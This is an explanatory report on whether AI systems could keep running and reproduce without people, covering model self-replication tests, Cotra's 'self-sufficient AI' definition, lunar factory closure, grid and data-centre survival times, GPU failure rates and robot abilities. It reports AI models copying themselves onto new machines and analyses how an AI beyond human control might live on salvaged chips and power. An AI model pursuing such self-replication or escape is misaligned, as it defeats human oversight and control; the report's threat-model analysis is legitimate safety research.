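# Could AI Systems Build and Maintain Their Own Infrastructure Without People?

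## What it would mean for AI to do without people

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents are software that runs on specialised computer chips. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and a large electricity supply. People make the chips, mine the materials for them, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. Space engineers have long asked whether machines could take over all of this work. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether AI systems that had slipped out of human control could keep running without human help.

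A simple test of whether AI can do without people is what would happen to it if everyone on Earth died today. The AI systems now running would continue without anyone attending them until the electricity or cooling failed, and then they would stay off. No existing robots could restart a power grid and maintain it by themselves, let alone make new chips to replace the ones that burn out.

### Copying software is the easy part

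A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, so anything that can copy a file can copy a model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes this copying as exact and says it takes few resources. In May 2026, Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* reported what may be the first demonstration, in a test, of AI models spreading copies of themselves without help. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that the stronger models tried could complete the whole process in simplified tests, and judged that small models might be months away from doing so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) still rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative", but it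 covers models only up to mid-2025.

None of this adds any computers. Every new copy runs on a machine that people built and draws power from a grid that people run, so the number of machines limits the number of copies. Better software can raise that limit somewhat. For instance, a large model can train a smaller one to imitate it, and more copies of the smaller model fit on the same chips. But such gains eventually run out, and after that more copies require more hardware.

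Hintze objects to this line of thought on the grounds that no living thing reproduces from scratch. Humans need certain amino acids that their bodies can't make, and a virus depends entirely on its host's metabolism, yet nobody concludes that humans and viruses fail to reproduce. There is no reason to hold software to a stricter standard when deciding whether an AI model counts as a replicator, but the narrower question here is what happens if people disappear. A virus does not outlast its hosts. An AI model that spreads across computers owned and powered by people is in much the same position, except that the computers would keep working for a while after the people were gone. To end that dependence, it would need an industry that draws on sunlight, ore and water and needs no human labour.

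### Cotra's definition

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, turned the test into a definition in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them, including the chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. By "indefinitely" she means until they reach hard physical limits.

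Cotra offers this as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which people now use to mean very different things. An AI could match people at every kind of desk work and still fail her test because it could not fix a blown electrical transformer. She notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had proposed a similar working definition of AGI a year earlier.

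As she points out, her definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI systems could run robots that build and repair power stations, but human crews still did that work. If the crews died, the AIs would have the skill but no robots on site, and they might not be able to build and place enough of them before the grid went down. By her definition, that population of AIs is not self-sufficient.

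Cotra counts this as an advantage, because she expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short. Once AI can do every part of its own production, she argues, AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to let it do so, since it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Her argument seems most convincing for AI companies and chip designers, who already automate as much of their own work as they can, and less convincing for a copper mine or an electric utility. She answers that AI companies could move into the slower parts of the supply chain themselves, which is possible but would mean buying or building a great deal of heavy industry. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra argues that self-sufficient AI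 is close, while Lee thinks it might never come.

She also expects a period in between when robots would do most of the physical work and AI most of the research. People would still handle odd tasks, and no one would be quite sure whether those people could be replaced.

### Adequacy, parity, supremacy

A later post in Planned Obsolescence describes that middle ground using three thresholds that any sector of the economy might cross. Cotra illustrates them with farming, and this report adds invented numbers. In a hypothetical district, people and machines together harvest 100,000 tonnes of grain a year.

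If people stopped doing any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit unused and the harvest would fall to zero. Removing the peasants in the year 1000 would also have eliminated the whole crop. If people kept working but lost their machines, Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%, so the district might bring in 8,000 tonnes. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive, so losing either one eliminates most or all of the harvest.

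AIs reach *adequacy* when their machines can first harvest anything at all without people, even 500 tonnes. They reach *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce the harvest more than losing the people would, for example because the machines alone could now manage 20,000 tonnes and the people alone only 8,000. They reach *supremacy* when the harvest would rise without the people, perhaps to 105,000 tonnes. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, since a human partner today adds nothing and may make the play worse by overruling the program.

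Cotra thinks no major sector has yet reached even adequacy, since each would still lose all its output without people. She adds that it would be hard to tell when a sector had reached it. No farmer will hand over the fields to machines that can bring in only half a percent of the crop, so nobody has a reason to run the experiment that would reveal adequacy. The lack of any unstaffed farm or factory is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least about what machines could barely manage if they had to.

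The opposite mistake, which is easier to make, is to treat adequacy in one sector as self-sufficiency. A farm that runs without farmers still buys its diesel, tyres and replacement parts from industries full of people. This is why Cotra treats "AI production" as a single sector that includes chips, chip factories, the makers of chip-factory equipment, power plants and everything else in the stack. Adequacy in that sector comes close to her self-sufficient population, but even that may fall short, because equipment wears out. Suppose 100,000 servers are running and each lasts ten years. Maintaining that number takes 10,000 new servers a year. If the unstaffed industry makes only 3,000 a year, the stock shrinks towards 30,000. It settles there only if the factories can also replace their own tools as fast as they wear out. Otherwise, output keeps falling, and so does the number of servers.

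### Running, repairing, replacing, expanding

People now keep AI systems' machines running, repair them, and make the replacement parts, and this work gets harder for AI to take over in roughly that order. Keeping machines running means balancing electricity supply against demand, supplying fuel to the power stations that burn it, and holding temperatures steady. Much of this is monitoring and control, which software can do well. Repair also requires physical work, such as a robot reaching a failed pump, removing the cover and fitting a new part. The new parts have to be manufactured too, although a well-stocked warehouse can delay that need for a time.

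Every component eventually needs replacing, including the spares in the warehouse, so the AI population will need factories as well as spares. The step from repair to replacement is probably the largest, because a repair crew can get by with tools and a storeroom, while replacement needs most of an industrial economy. Expansion needs the same economy with capacity to spare, plus new mines, sites and power lines. Cotra would add several long-term jobs: finding substitutes when a material runs short, coping with heat and pollution from the machines' own industry, and preparing for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids.

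Making a new server starts with ore, which mines and refineries turn into materials such as steel, copper and very pure silicon. Machine tools, which cut, grind and press metal into precise shapes, turn some of those materials into parts for other machines, including robots. Chip factories turn the silicon into processors. All of these need electricity, buildings, and trucks, ships or trains to move things between them. These industries also depend on each other's products. A modern excavator at a mine, for example, contains both steel made from mined ore and chips.

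In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) tries to list every technology AI would need to do without people, and sorts the 21 he identifies into five groups. They include obvious needs, such as energy supply and self-repair, and others that are easy to overlook, such as diagnosing faults before they spread, keeping the right spare parts in stock, and predicting when hardware will reach the end of its life. He also concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but that estimate deserves little weight because it rests on difficulty scores he got by asking chatbots available at the time.

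### Von Neumann's machine

For a long time, people offered arguments that seemed to prove a machine couldn't copy itself. They reasoned that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. Because that description is part of the machine, it must also contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem by having the machine use its description twice. The machine first reads the description as instructions and builds what it specifies. Then it copies the description without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. The description never has to contain itself, so there is no regress. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

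Von Neumann pictured the device as a machine with an arm and a memory tape, floating in a "sea" of spare parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes the procedure. Following the tape, the machine picks up a part, checks it against the instructions, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. When it has the right part, it finds the next one and joins the two, and it repeats this until a second machine is complete except for a blank tape. The first machine then copies its own tape onto the blank and switches the new machine on.

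So there is no logical barrier, but the sea supplies finished parts, and how much the machine does for itself depends on what counts as a part. The NASA team gave the absurd example of a robot whose only task is to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It "reproduces" each time it does so. An AI model that copies its weights onto someone else's server is similar. It does make a copy, but nearly all of the work happened elsewhere. At the other extreme, nobody would ask a machine to account for every atom. Any useful answer has to start from materials that are available without anyone's help, which in practice means rock, water, air and sunlight.

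### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought a team together at the University of Santa Clara, in California, to work out what such an answer might look like. The team designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and make copies of itself from lunar soil. They allowed one year for it to unpack, after which it would make 100 tonnes of its own components every year, enough for one complete copy.

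The design has eight subsystems. Mining robots dig the soil and haul it to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements. A fabrication section casts and machines parts, and an assembly section builds them into working machines. Five paving robots melt soil into slabs for the factory to stand on. A central computer directs everything from under a canopy of solar cells, and a network of radio beacons helps the mobile robots navigate. The team estimated the mass of the solar canopy at 22 tonnes, the paving robots at 12, and the chemical plant at 15 to 76. Estimates for the whole factory ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, with a power demand of about half a megawatt to 11.5 megawatts.

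Those are wide ranges, and the team called the figures crude estimates for a proof of principle. The figure for electronics is the most doubtful. The table of masses lists about 3 tonnes, in brackets, for making electronics, though every robot in the factory needs a working computer.

The most useful idea from the exercise is closure, the share of its own needs that a production system can supply. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who set out the same design in a shorter paper, divide closure into three kinds. A system has *matter closure* if it can obtain and shape every material and part it contains. It has *energy closure* if it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. It has *information closure* if it can direct all the work itself. In 1980 information looked like a serious gap, and the designers considered having operators on Earth run the factory by remote control. Progress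 in AI bears most directly on this gap. An AI that could plan and supervise an entire factory would close it, but the factory would still lack any parts it couldn't make, such as ball bearings.

A system may also make too few of the parts it can make, or make them too late, so Freitas and Zachary ask whether the factory can make all its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. The system whose servers wore out faster than their replacements arrived failed only on speed.

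Filling a gap tends to open others. If a robot needs ball bearings, the factory needs a machine to grind them, and the grinder needs abrasive wheels and a hardened spindle, which also have to be made. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for this chain to end, based on *r*, the average number of new parts the system must add to make each part it already has. If the system starts with 1,000 parts, making them requires 1,000*r* more, making those requires another 1,000*r*², and so on. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. If *r* is below 1, the total is 1,000/(1 − *r*), which is 2,000 parts when *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 when it is 0.9. Using the same machines for several jobs keeps *r* down, since a lathe that already makes shafts for the robots can also make spindles for the grinder.

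The last 10% of matter closure is much harder to reach than the first 90%. The designers calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished machine. Reaching 90% closure would take between 2 and 14 kilograms. Complete closure would take 45 kilograms for their own design, which used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for a factory built from the 84 elements in their estimate based on American industry. These figures don't apply on Earth, which has concentrated ores that the Moon's soil lacks. But a few rare ingredients would probably account for most of the effort on Earth too, so a design that avoids them would be far easier to close.

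Because of that cost, the team thought it might make more sense to settle for 90 to 95% and ship in the rest. They called the imports "vitamin parts", small amounts of essential items that the factory can't easily make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put achievable closure at 90 to 96%, and people still repeat the figure. In one such design, on the National Space Society's website, about 4,400 of the 100,000 tonnes of yearly output came from Earth, because the Moon lacked the material or the part was too hard to make in space. But that factory made components for solar power satellites, not more factories. A plant that copies itself also has to make its own production equipment, and *Are self replicating machines feasible* stresses that closure has to cover the tools that make the components as well as the components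 themselves. So 96% is an estimate for an easier problem, and no one has measured it on a plant that reproduces.

### The thing that reproduces is an economy

The machines in the lunar design can copy themselves only as a complete set, whereas the popular image of self-replication is a single robot that builds another. The mining robot relies on the casting section for its bucket and digs the soil that the casting section uses.

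Factories in which robots build robots are not new. Freitas and Zachary describe one that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open near Lake Yamanaka, with only 100 supervisory staff. But such a plant does the assembly, while its steel, electronics and electricity come from outside. Likewise, a humanoid robot with perfect hands could assemble other humanoid robots only if someone delivered the motors and chips.

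The world's factories together include the machines that made all their other machines. Complete matter closure therefore already exists at the scale of the world economy, with billions of people inside it. An old argument mentioned by the NASA team, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could make an assembly line, doesn't apply to industry as a whole. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and later designs haven't settled it. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, under remote control and with only partial closure, and reaching full closure over about 20 years, when the equipment would weigh at least 156 tonnes. These results come from simple models. How hard self-sufficiency would be depends heavily on where the true minimum lies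 between 156 tonnes and the whole of world industry.

Until closure is complete, imports limit growth. Suppose a 100-tonne plant can make 96% of the mass of a copy of itself, and that it and all its descendants each make one copy per round. Each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports.

| Round | Plants at the end | Imports this round (tonnes) | Imports so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
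| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,092 |

After ten rounds there are 1,023 plants besides the original, and building them has taken 4,092 tonnes of imports. The eleventh round alone would take another 4,096. If deliveries stop at that point, growth stops too, because each of the 1,024 plants can make only 96 tonnes of a successor, which won't work without the imported parts. The existing plants will run only until their own imported parts wear out.

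With a stockpile of 400 tonnes of the right parts, the plants could make another 100 copies before running out. At 99.9% closure, each copy would need only 100 kilograms from outside, and all 1,023 copies would need about 102 tonnes, which would fit in a warehouse. A stockpile and high closure could therefore keep a machine economy growing for some time after its suppliers had gone. But closure by weight is a poor guide to difficulty, because engineers leave the light, intricate parts until last. The first example on NASA's list of such parts is microelectronics, which an AI population needs to run.

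## How long existing power stations and data centres would run unattended

If nobody came to work tomorrow, AI systems in most places would lose electricity within a day or so. Most of their chips could work for years more with power and cooling, so how long today's machines would run depends mostly on whether an AI could keep a power source going.

### Why the grid fails first

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from moment to moment. If they produce too little, the generators slow down, and if they slow too much, equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage. In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas unable to generate enough power, and operators had to cut off customers to reduce demand (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*).

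A sudden fall in demand is also dangerous. When India's prime minister asked the country to switch off its lights for nine minutes in April 2020, grid operators spent two days preparing, according to EPRI Journal. They turned down coal stations in advance and ran hydroelectric stations at full capacity, because hydro can change its output much faster. If everyone died, supply and demand would both change within hours, without any such preparation.

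Software makes many of the fine adjustments, but people still supervise it. According to Electric Energy Online, a typical control centre has more than a dozen people on shift around the clock, with a second centre ready to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* reported that at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, grid operators worried that mass illness among essential workers could leave power stations and lines damaged or inoperable.

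One of the more detailed estimates of how long the grid would run without people comes from Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, an answer to a reader's question that draws on long experience in power-station control rooms. Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and that much of the North American system would be unstable within 12. After 24 hours, nearly all of the United States and Canada would be dark, except for a few rural areas near hydro stations.

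*Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013), by the American energy think tank RMI, also estimates that coal and gas stations would shut down, or "trip", within 24 hours without fuel deliveries. Each trip lowers the voltage on nearby lines, which makes automatic protection devices disconnect more of the network.

These are informed guesses, but the North American blackout of August 2003 gives them some support. More than 265 power stations shut down within a few hours, even with operators at work throughout. By acting quickly, the operators kept an "island" of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York, which they later used to restart the rest. Una thinks the island would never have formed without them. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote and supplies much less today. That change probably wouldn't keep the grid running much longer, because gas-fired stations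 need pressure in their pipelines, and most solar and wind farms switch off when the grid around them fails.

### Which power stations would last longest

Individual stations could keep running after the grid failed if they were disconnected from it cleanly. The estimates below are from Una, except the solar estimate, which is from RMI.

| Power source | Running time with no staff | What would probably stop it |
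|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, empty fuel bunkers |
| Gas, with a steam stage | A day or two | More moving parts to watch, falling pipeline pressure |
| Gas, simple turbine | Up to about 3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault, or a step that requires an operator |
| Hydro | Days to weeks | Equipment failure |
| Solar with batteries | Days to possibly years | Equipment failure |

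Coal stations would run unattended for the shortest time because coal needs constant handling. Bulldozers push it from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold enough for between 8 and a little over 24 hours, but output can start to fall after 2 to 4 hours. According to Una, a typical coal station also has a critical alarm every one to three hours that someone has to deal with. A nuclear station can go about 500 days between refuellings, so without operators it would stop long before it ran out of fuel.

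RMI's upper figure for solar is the least certain. It is for a microgrid, a small local network with its own generation, storage and controls, and it comes from an article meant to persuade communities to build them. Still, running for years is at least plausible, because a solar panel needs no fuel and has no moving parts.

Utilities already run many hydro stations and most substations, where transformers change the voltage, from distant control rooms with nobody on site. Una once worked at a gas-turbine station that ran essentially unattended for three days at a time, with operators only turning it down at night and up again in the morning. An AI with access to the controls could probably do that job, but it would need robots capable of repairs to replace the crew that drives out when a breaker jams.

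Power stations could run much longer if staff had time to prepare. Una also considers a slower disaster, in which staff can cut off most customers and split the grid into islands. Coal stations would then have 45 to 60 days of fuel in their piles, which might last six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear stations could run for a year or more before refuelling, which needs many specialists. Hydro stations could run until an essential part wore out. Gas-fired stations, however, usually store little or no fuel. An AI could plan the islands and open the switches, but coal stations would also need a way to move coal from the pile onto the conveyor.

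### Inside the data centre

When the grid fails, a data centre runs on batteries for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. RMI estimates a 40% failure rate for emergency generators at places such as hospitals and military bases, and expects most of them to last no more than a day or two with nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil. Data centres' backup power is probably more reliable, since operators install spare generators and test them often, but their tanks also run dry within days.

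The pumps and fans that cool the servers use the same power supply as the servers. If cooling stopped while the servers were at full load, a hall of AI chips could overheat within minutes. The chips would then slow down and shut off, which generally protects them from damage. Most of the machines would therefore still work after a blackout if power returned.

If the power stayed on, the rest of the building would wear out slowly. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives lifetimes of 25 years for the power equipment, 20 for cooling and 9 for storage at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. These lifetimes are for equipment that staff look after.

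Networks are also fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their rack switches fail each month. If nobody repaired them, about 95% would still work after seven years. The switches crash or have critical errors at a similar rate, 0.051% a month, and each one serves many servers.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Cooling caused 2 of the interruptions and solid-state disks caused 30. A firmware bug caused a growing number of the disk failures. The failure of one disk matters little if a thousand others store the same model weights.

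### Project Natick

To test servers that nobody could reach, Microsoft lowered a data centre called Northern Isles to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, in spring 2018 and retrieved it in July 2020. The sealed cylinder held 864 servers in 12 racks at a depth of 117 feet (36 metres). Seawater cooled the servers, and the cylinder contained nitrogen, which corrodes electronics less than oxygen does, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*.

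Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that 6 of 855 submerged servers failed (0.7%), compared with 8 of 135 (5.9%) in a parallel group on land. The submerged rate is about one-eighth of the rate on land, which matches the figure on Microsoft's *Project Natick* page. ITPro gives a count of eight failures among 864 servers. By either count, the submerged servers failed at a rate of about half a percent a year or less.

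Before the test, Microsoft's team suspected that oxygen, humidity, temperature changes and bumps from people replacing broken parts shorten the life of servers on land. Keeping people out may have helped, but the experiment changed several of these conditions at once, so its results can't separate their effects. Although the land group was small, an eightfold difference in failure rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

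Project Natick showed that a sealed data centre can run for two years with nobody inside to maintain it. However, its electricity came from outside, and people on shore monitored the servers. Each rack of servers also gave off far less heat than a rack of today's AI chips, which need much more elaborate cooling.

### How often AI chips fail

Most of the evidence on AI chips comes from training runs, in which thousands of GPUs work in step and one fault can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run at Meta on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory caused 72. Together these faults affected about 1.3% of the GPUs, or 9% a year at the same rate. Automation dealt with nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

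Meta's newer log suggests a lower failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 30% of them caused by GPU and memory faults. With eight GPUs to a server, those faults would affect about 3% of GPUs a year. They credit fixes for particular faults and the quick removal of faulty chips. But they also report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times as many failures per GPU. If GPU and memory faults caused 30% of those too, the yearly figure would be back at about 9%.

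These are rates of interruption, and many of the chips involved had not failed permanently. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and another in which it resolved 73% of failures on 256 GPUs.

Data on Nvidia's newer B200 chips show a similar pattern. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures among 504 of these chips in 55 days. Ten of the failures produced an Nvidia error code, and the recommended response to each was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

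A few bad machines also cause a large share of the trouble. At Lablup's site, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) calculates that leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error would raise the average time between errors from 67 to 190 hours of running per server. An unattended fleet that switched off its worst chips early might therefore have fewer failures later.

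*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much worse figures from IBM, where 2 to 5% of hardware fails each month and many failures need repair by the vendor. Without repairs, 22 to 46% of the hardware would fail within a year. But these rates cover more than GPUs, and vendors also repair hardware that is still usable.

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs. The first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the machine for 1,127 of them, and a memory error that the chip couldn't correct for 3,093. Together these make up 22% of the GPUs, or about 4% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss rate of 30% a year, based on a statement that Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Both rates can't be right for the whole machine. The 2.8-year average probably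 covers only the GPUs that failed, which would make 30% far too high a rate for all of them.

Titan did not run unattended, however. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* mentions three rounds of hardware rework, including one on the GPUs' circuit boards. It also finds that the GPUs' reliability depended strongly on how well they were cooled.

### How many of a million chips would be left

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of a GPU at 5 to 7 years. GPUs at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, do intensive work for 5 to 6 years and lighter work for several more, about ten years in all. Service life doesn't depend only on when chips fail, because owners often retire working chips when newer ones can do more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't buy newer chips wouldn't have that reason to retire its old ones.

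As chips age with use, their transistors slow down. Some chips compensate by raising the voltage, which makes them age faster. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) models this process over ten years, so predictions beyond that have less support.

The table assumes that an AI population starts with a million working accelerators and that a fixed share of those still working fails permanently each year. At 9%, 910,000 are left after one year and 828,100 after two. The 3% and 9% rates come from Meta's logs and treat every GPU or memory fault as permanent, while 30% is a pessimistic case. In the rows with spares, robots have collected another million working accelerators from elsewhere and install one whenever an accelerator fails.

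| Lost per year | Spares | Working after 3 years | After 7 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 913,000 | 808,000 | 633,000 |
| 3% | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 9% | None | 754,000 | 517,000 | 243,000 |
| 9% | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 693,000 |
| 30% | None | 343,000 | 82,000 | 5,000 |
| 30% | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 274,000 | 16,000 |

At 9%, the spares run out in the twelfth year, and the number of working chips then falls as it would have from the start without spares. The 15-year figures in the 3% and 9% rows are probably too high, because chips may fail faster as they age. The rows without spares also leave out failures in the rest of the server. A dead power supply can disable eight working GPUs until something moves them to another machine.

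An AI could make its chips last longer by running them cool and slow, or by using only some of them. If it had a million chips, ran 100,000 and stored the rest, losing 9% of the running chips each year would use up 9,000 spares a year. The spares would last a century if they didn't deteriorate in storage. Parts such as capacitors do, but a few decades seems possible.

### Could an AI live on salvage?

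Some writers on AI risk think these leftovers would be enough. They imagine an AI as capable as a brilliant human engineer, running on one chip with a solar panel and operating two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each added chip runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair each other. With almost all other demand for electricity gone, the AI can use whatever power remains. Making new chips might take a very long time, but the AI would be able to keep running for that long.

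Skeptics argue that modern machines depend on constant deliveries of fuel and parts, and that if these stopped, power stations would fail within weeks at most, along with everything that depends on them. They also doubt that robots made from scrap would work well, and expect each generation to be clumsier and less reliable than the one before.

Most of the grid would probably be down within a day, perhaps sooner than the opponents claim. The loss of other demand wouldn't prevent this, because a sudden fall in demand can make power stations shut down automatically. Lower demand would help only after something had isolated a working station from the grid and matched its output to a data centre's needs. A hydro station would be the best candidate.

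Even if 30% of the chips failed each year, about a third would still work after three years. Solar power would remove the need for fuel. If each accelerator, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, and a square metre of panel averages 30 watts over day and night, each accelerator needs 50 square metres of panels. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need 5 square kilometres, less than the largest solar farms cover today. Running through a 14-hour night would take 21 kilowatt-hours of storage per accelerator, about a third of an electric car's battery, though the AI could avoid this by stopping at night.

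The plan could still fail if each robot needs too many chips to work well. If one chip is enough, 100,000 chips could run 100,000 robots. If each robot needs 10,000, the same chips could run only ten, which would struggle to look after 5 square kilometres of solar panels. Today's robots use far fewer than 10,000 chips each, but they are also nowhere near skilled enough for this work.

How long the power stations and data centres would run also depends on how long the robots last. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. A thousand robots like that would need about 52,000 new motors a year. Scavenging could supply some of them, but not for long. An AI with only two such robots could lose both in the first week.

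The start would be the most dangerous time. An AI in an ordinary data centre would shut down when the grid failed or a few days later. Most rooftop solar systems also stop when the grid fails and would need rewiring, which the AI couldn't do while it was off. For salvage to work, at least one copy of the AI would need its own power supply before the blackout, with capable robots and spare parts nearby. With these, a small AI population might last for years or even decades on what people had left behind. It would still not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense until it could make new chips.

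## Robots that can do manual work, and how fast they can be made

Robots looking after a salvaged data centre would have to change pumps, run cables, rewire solar panels and repair each other. The best humanoid robots can now repeat one simple factory job for hours and succeed at least 96% of the time, but they still need training for each job and often fail at delicate ones. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the world's current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year.

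### Humanoids in factories

In 2025 a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, picking up sheet-metal parts and positioning them for welding. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, which is roughly one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out that the robot did only this task, while people nearby moved between jobs and dealt with anything unusual.

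At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings for cars, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids load parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they handled over 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. Each part takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps, plus more training to cope with oil stains and changing light. They ran for about 1,000 hours over the year. This is probably their combined total, because 1,000 hours each would have been enough for more than a million parts. If so, each robot worked the equivalent of only about two 40-hour weeks.

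Robots' success rates are rising quickly. At Xiaomi's electric-car factory, where humanoids have sorted parts for a full eight-hour shift, the rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). In November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that controls robots. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which the model controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. His colleague Carolina Parada says developers have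 to choose between accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many.

A robot that loads a part every 40 seconds makes 90 attempts an hour, so even with a 98% success rate it fails almost twice an hour. At 99.9% it fails about once every 11 hours, and at 99.99% once every four or five days. Failures matter more when they stop the work. A robot can pick up a bracket it has dropped, but a bracket jammed in a machine may stop the line until someone removes it. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. That rate implies about five badly folded napkins, but a badly folded napkin doesn't stop the work.

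Figure has run its humanoids for longer than that. It planned an eight-hour package-sorting test, then let it continue. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that three robots passed 24 hours and 28,000 packages. techAU's *Figure's fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* reports that four robots taking turns had sorted more than 80,000 after 64 hours. That is about one package every three seconds, close to a worker's speed, whereas in an earlier one-hour test a Figure robot was about four times slower than a person. The robots still misjudged some grips and dropped some bags. Because a faulty robot could leave for maintenance while another took its place, the 64-hour run doesn't show how long one robot can work between repairs.

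### Unfamiliar places and delicate tasks

A robot doing repairs has to work with whatever it finds. Homes test that ability better than factories, which can arrange parts and lighting to suit the robot. In September 2026, Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

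Delicate finger work is also difficult for robots. DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, on Apollo 2 robots with five-fingered hands and on a pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers. The success rates below come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and, for insertion, from eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

| Task | Fingers | Success |
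|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | Five | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five | 32% |
| Precise insertion | Two | 89.6% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two | 74.2% |

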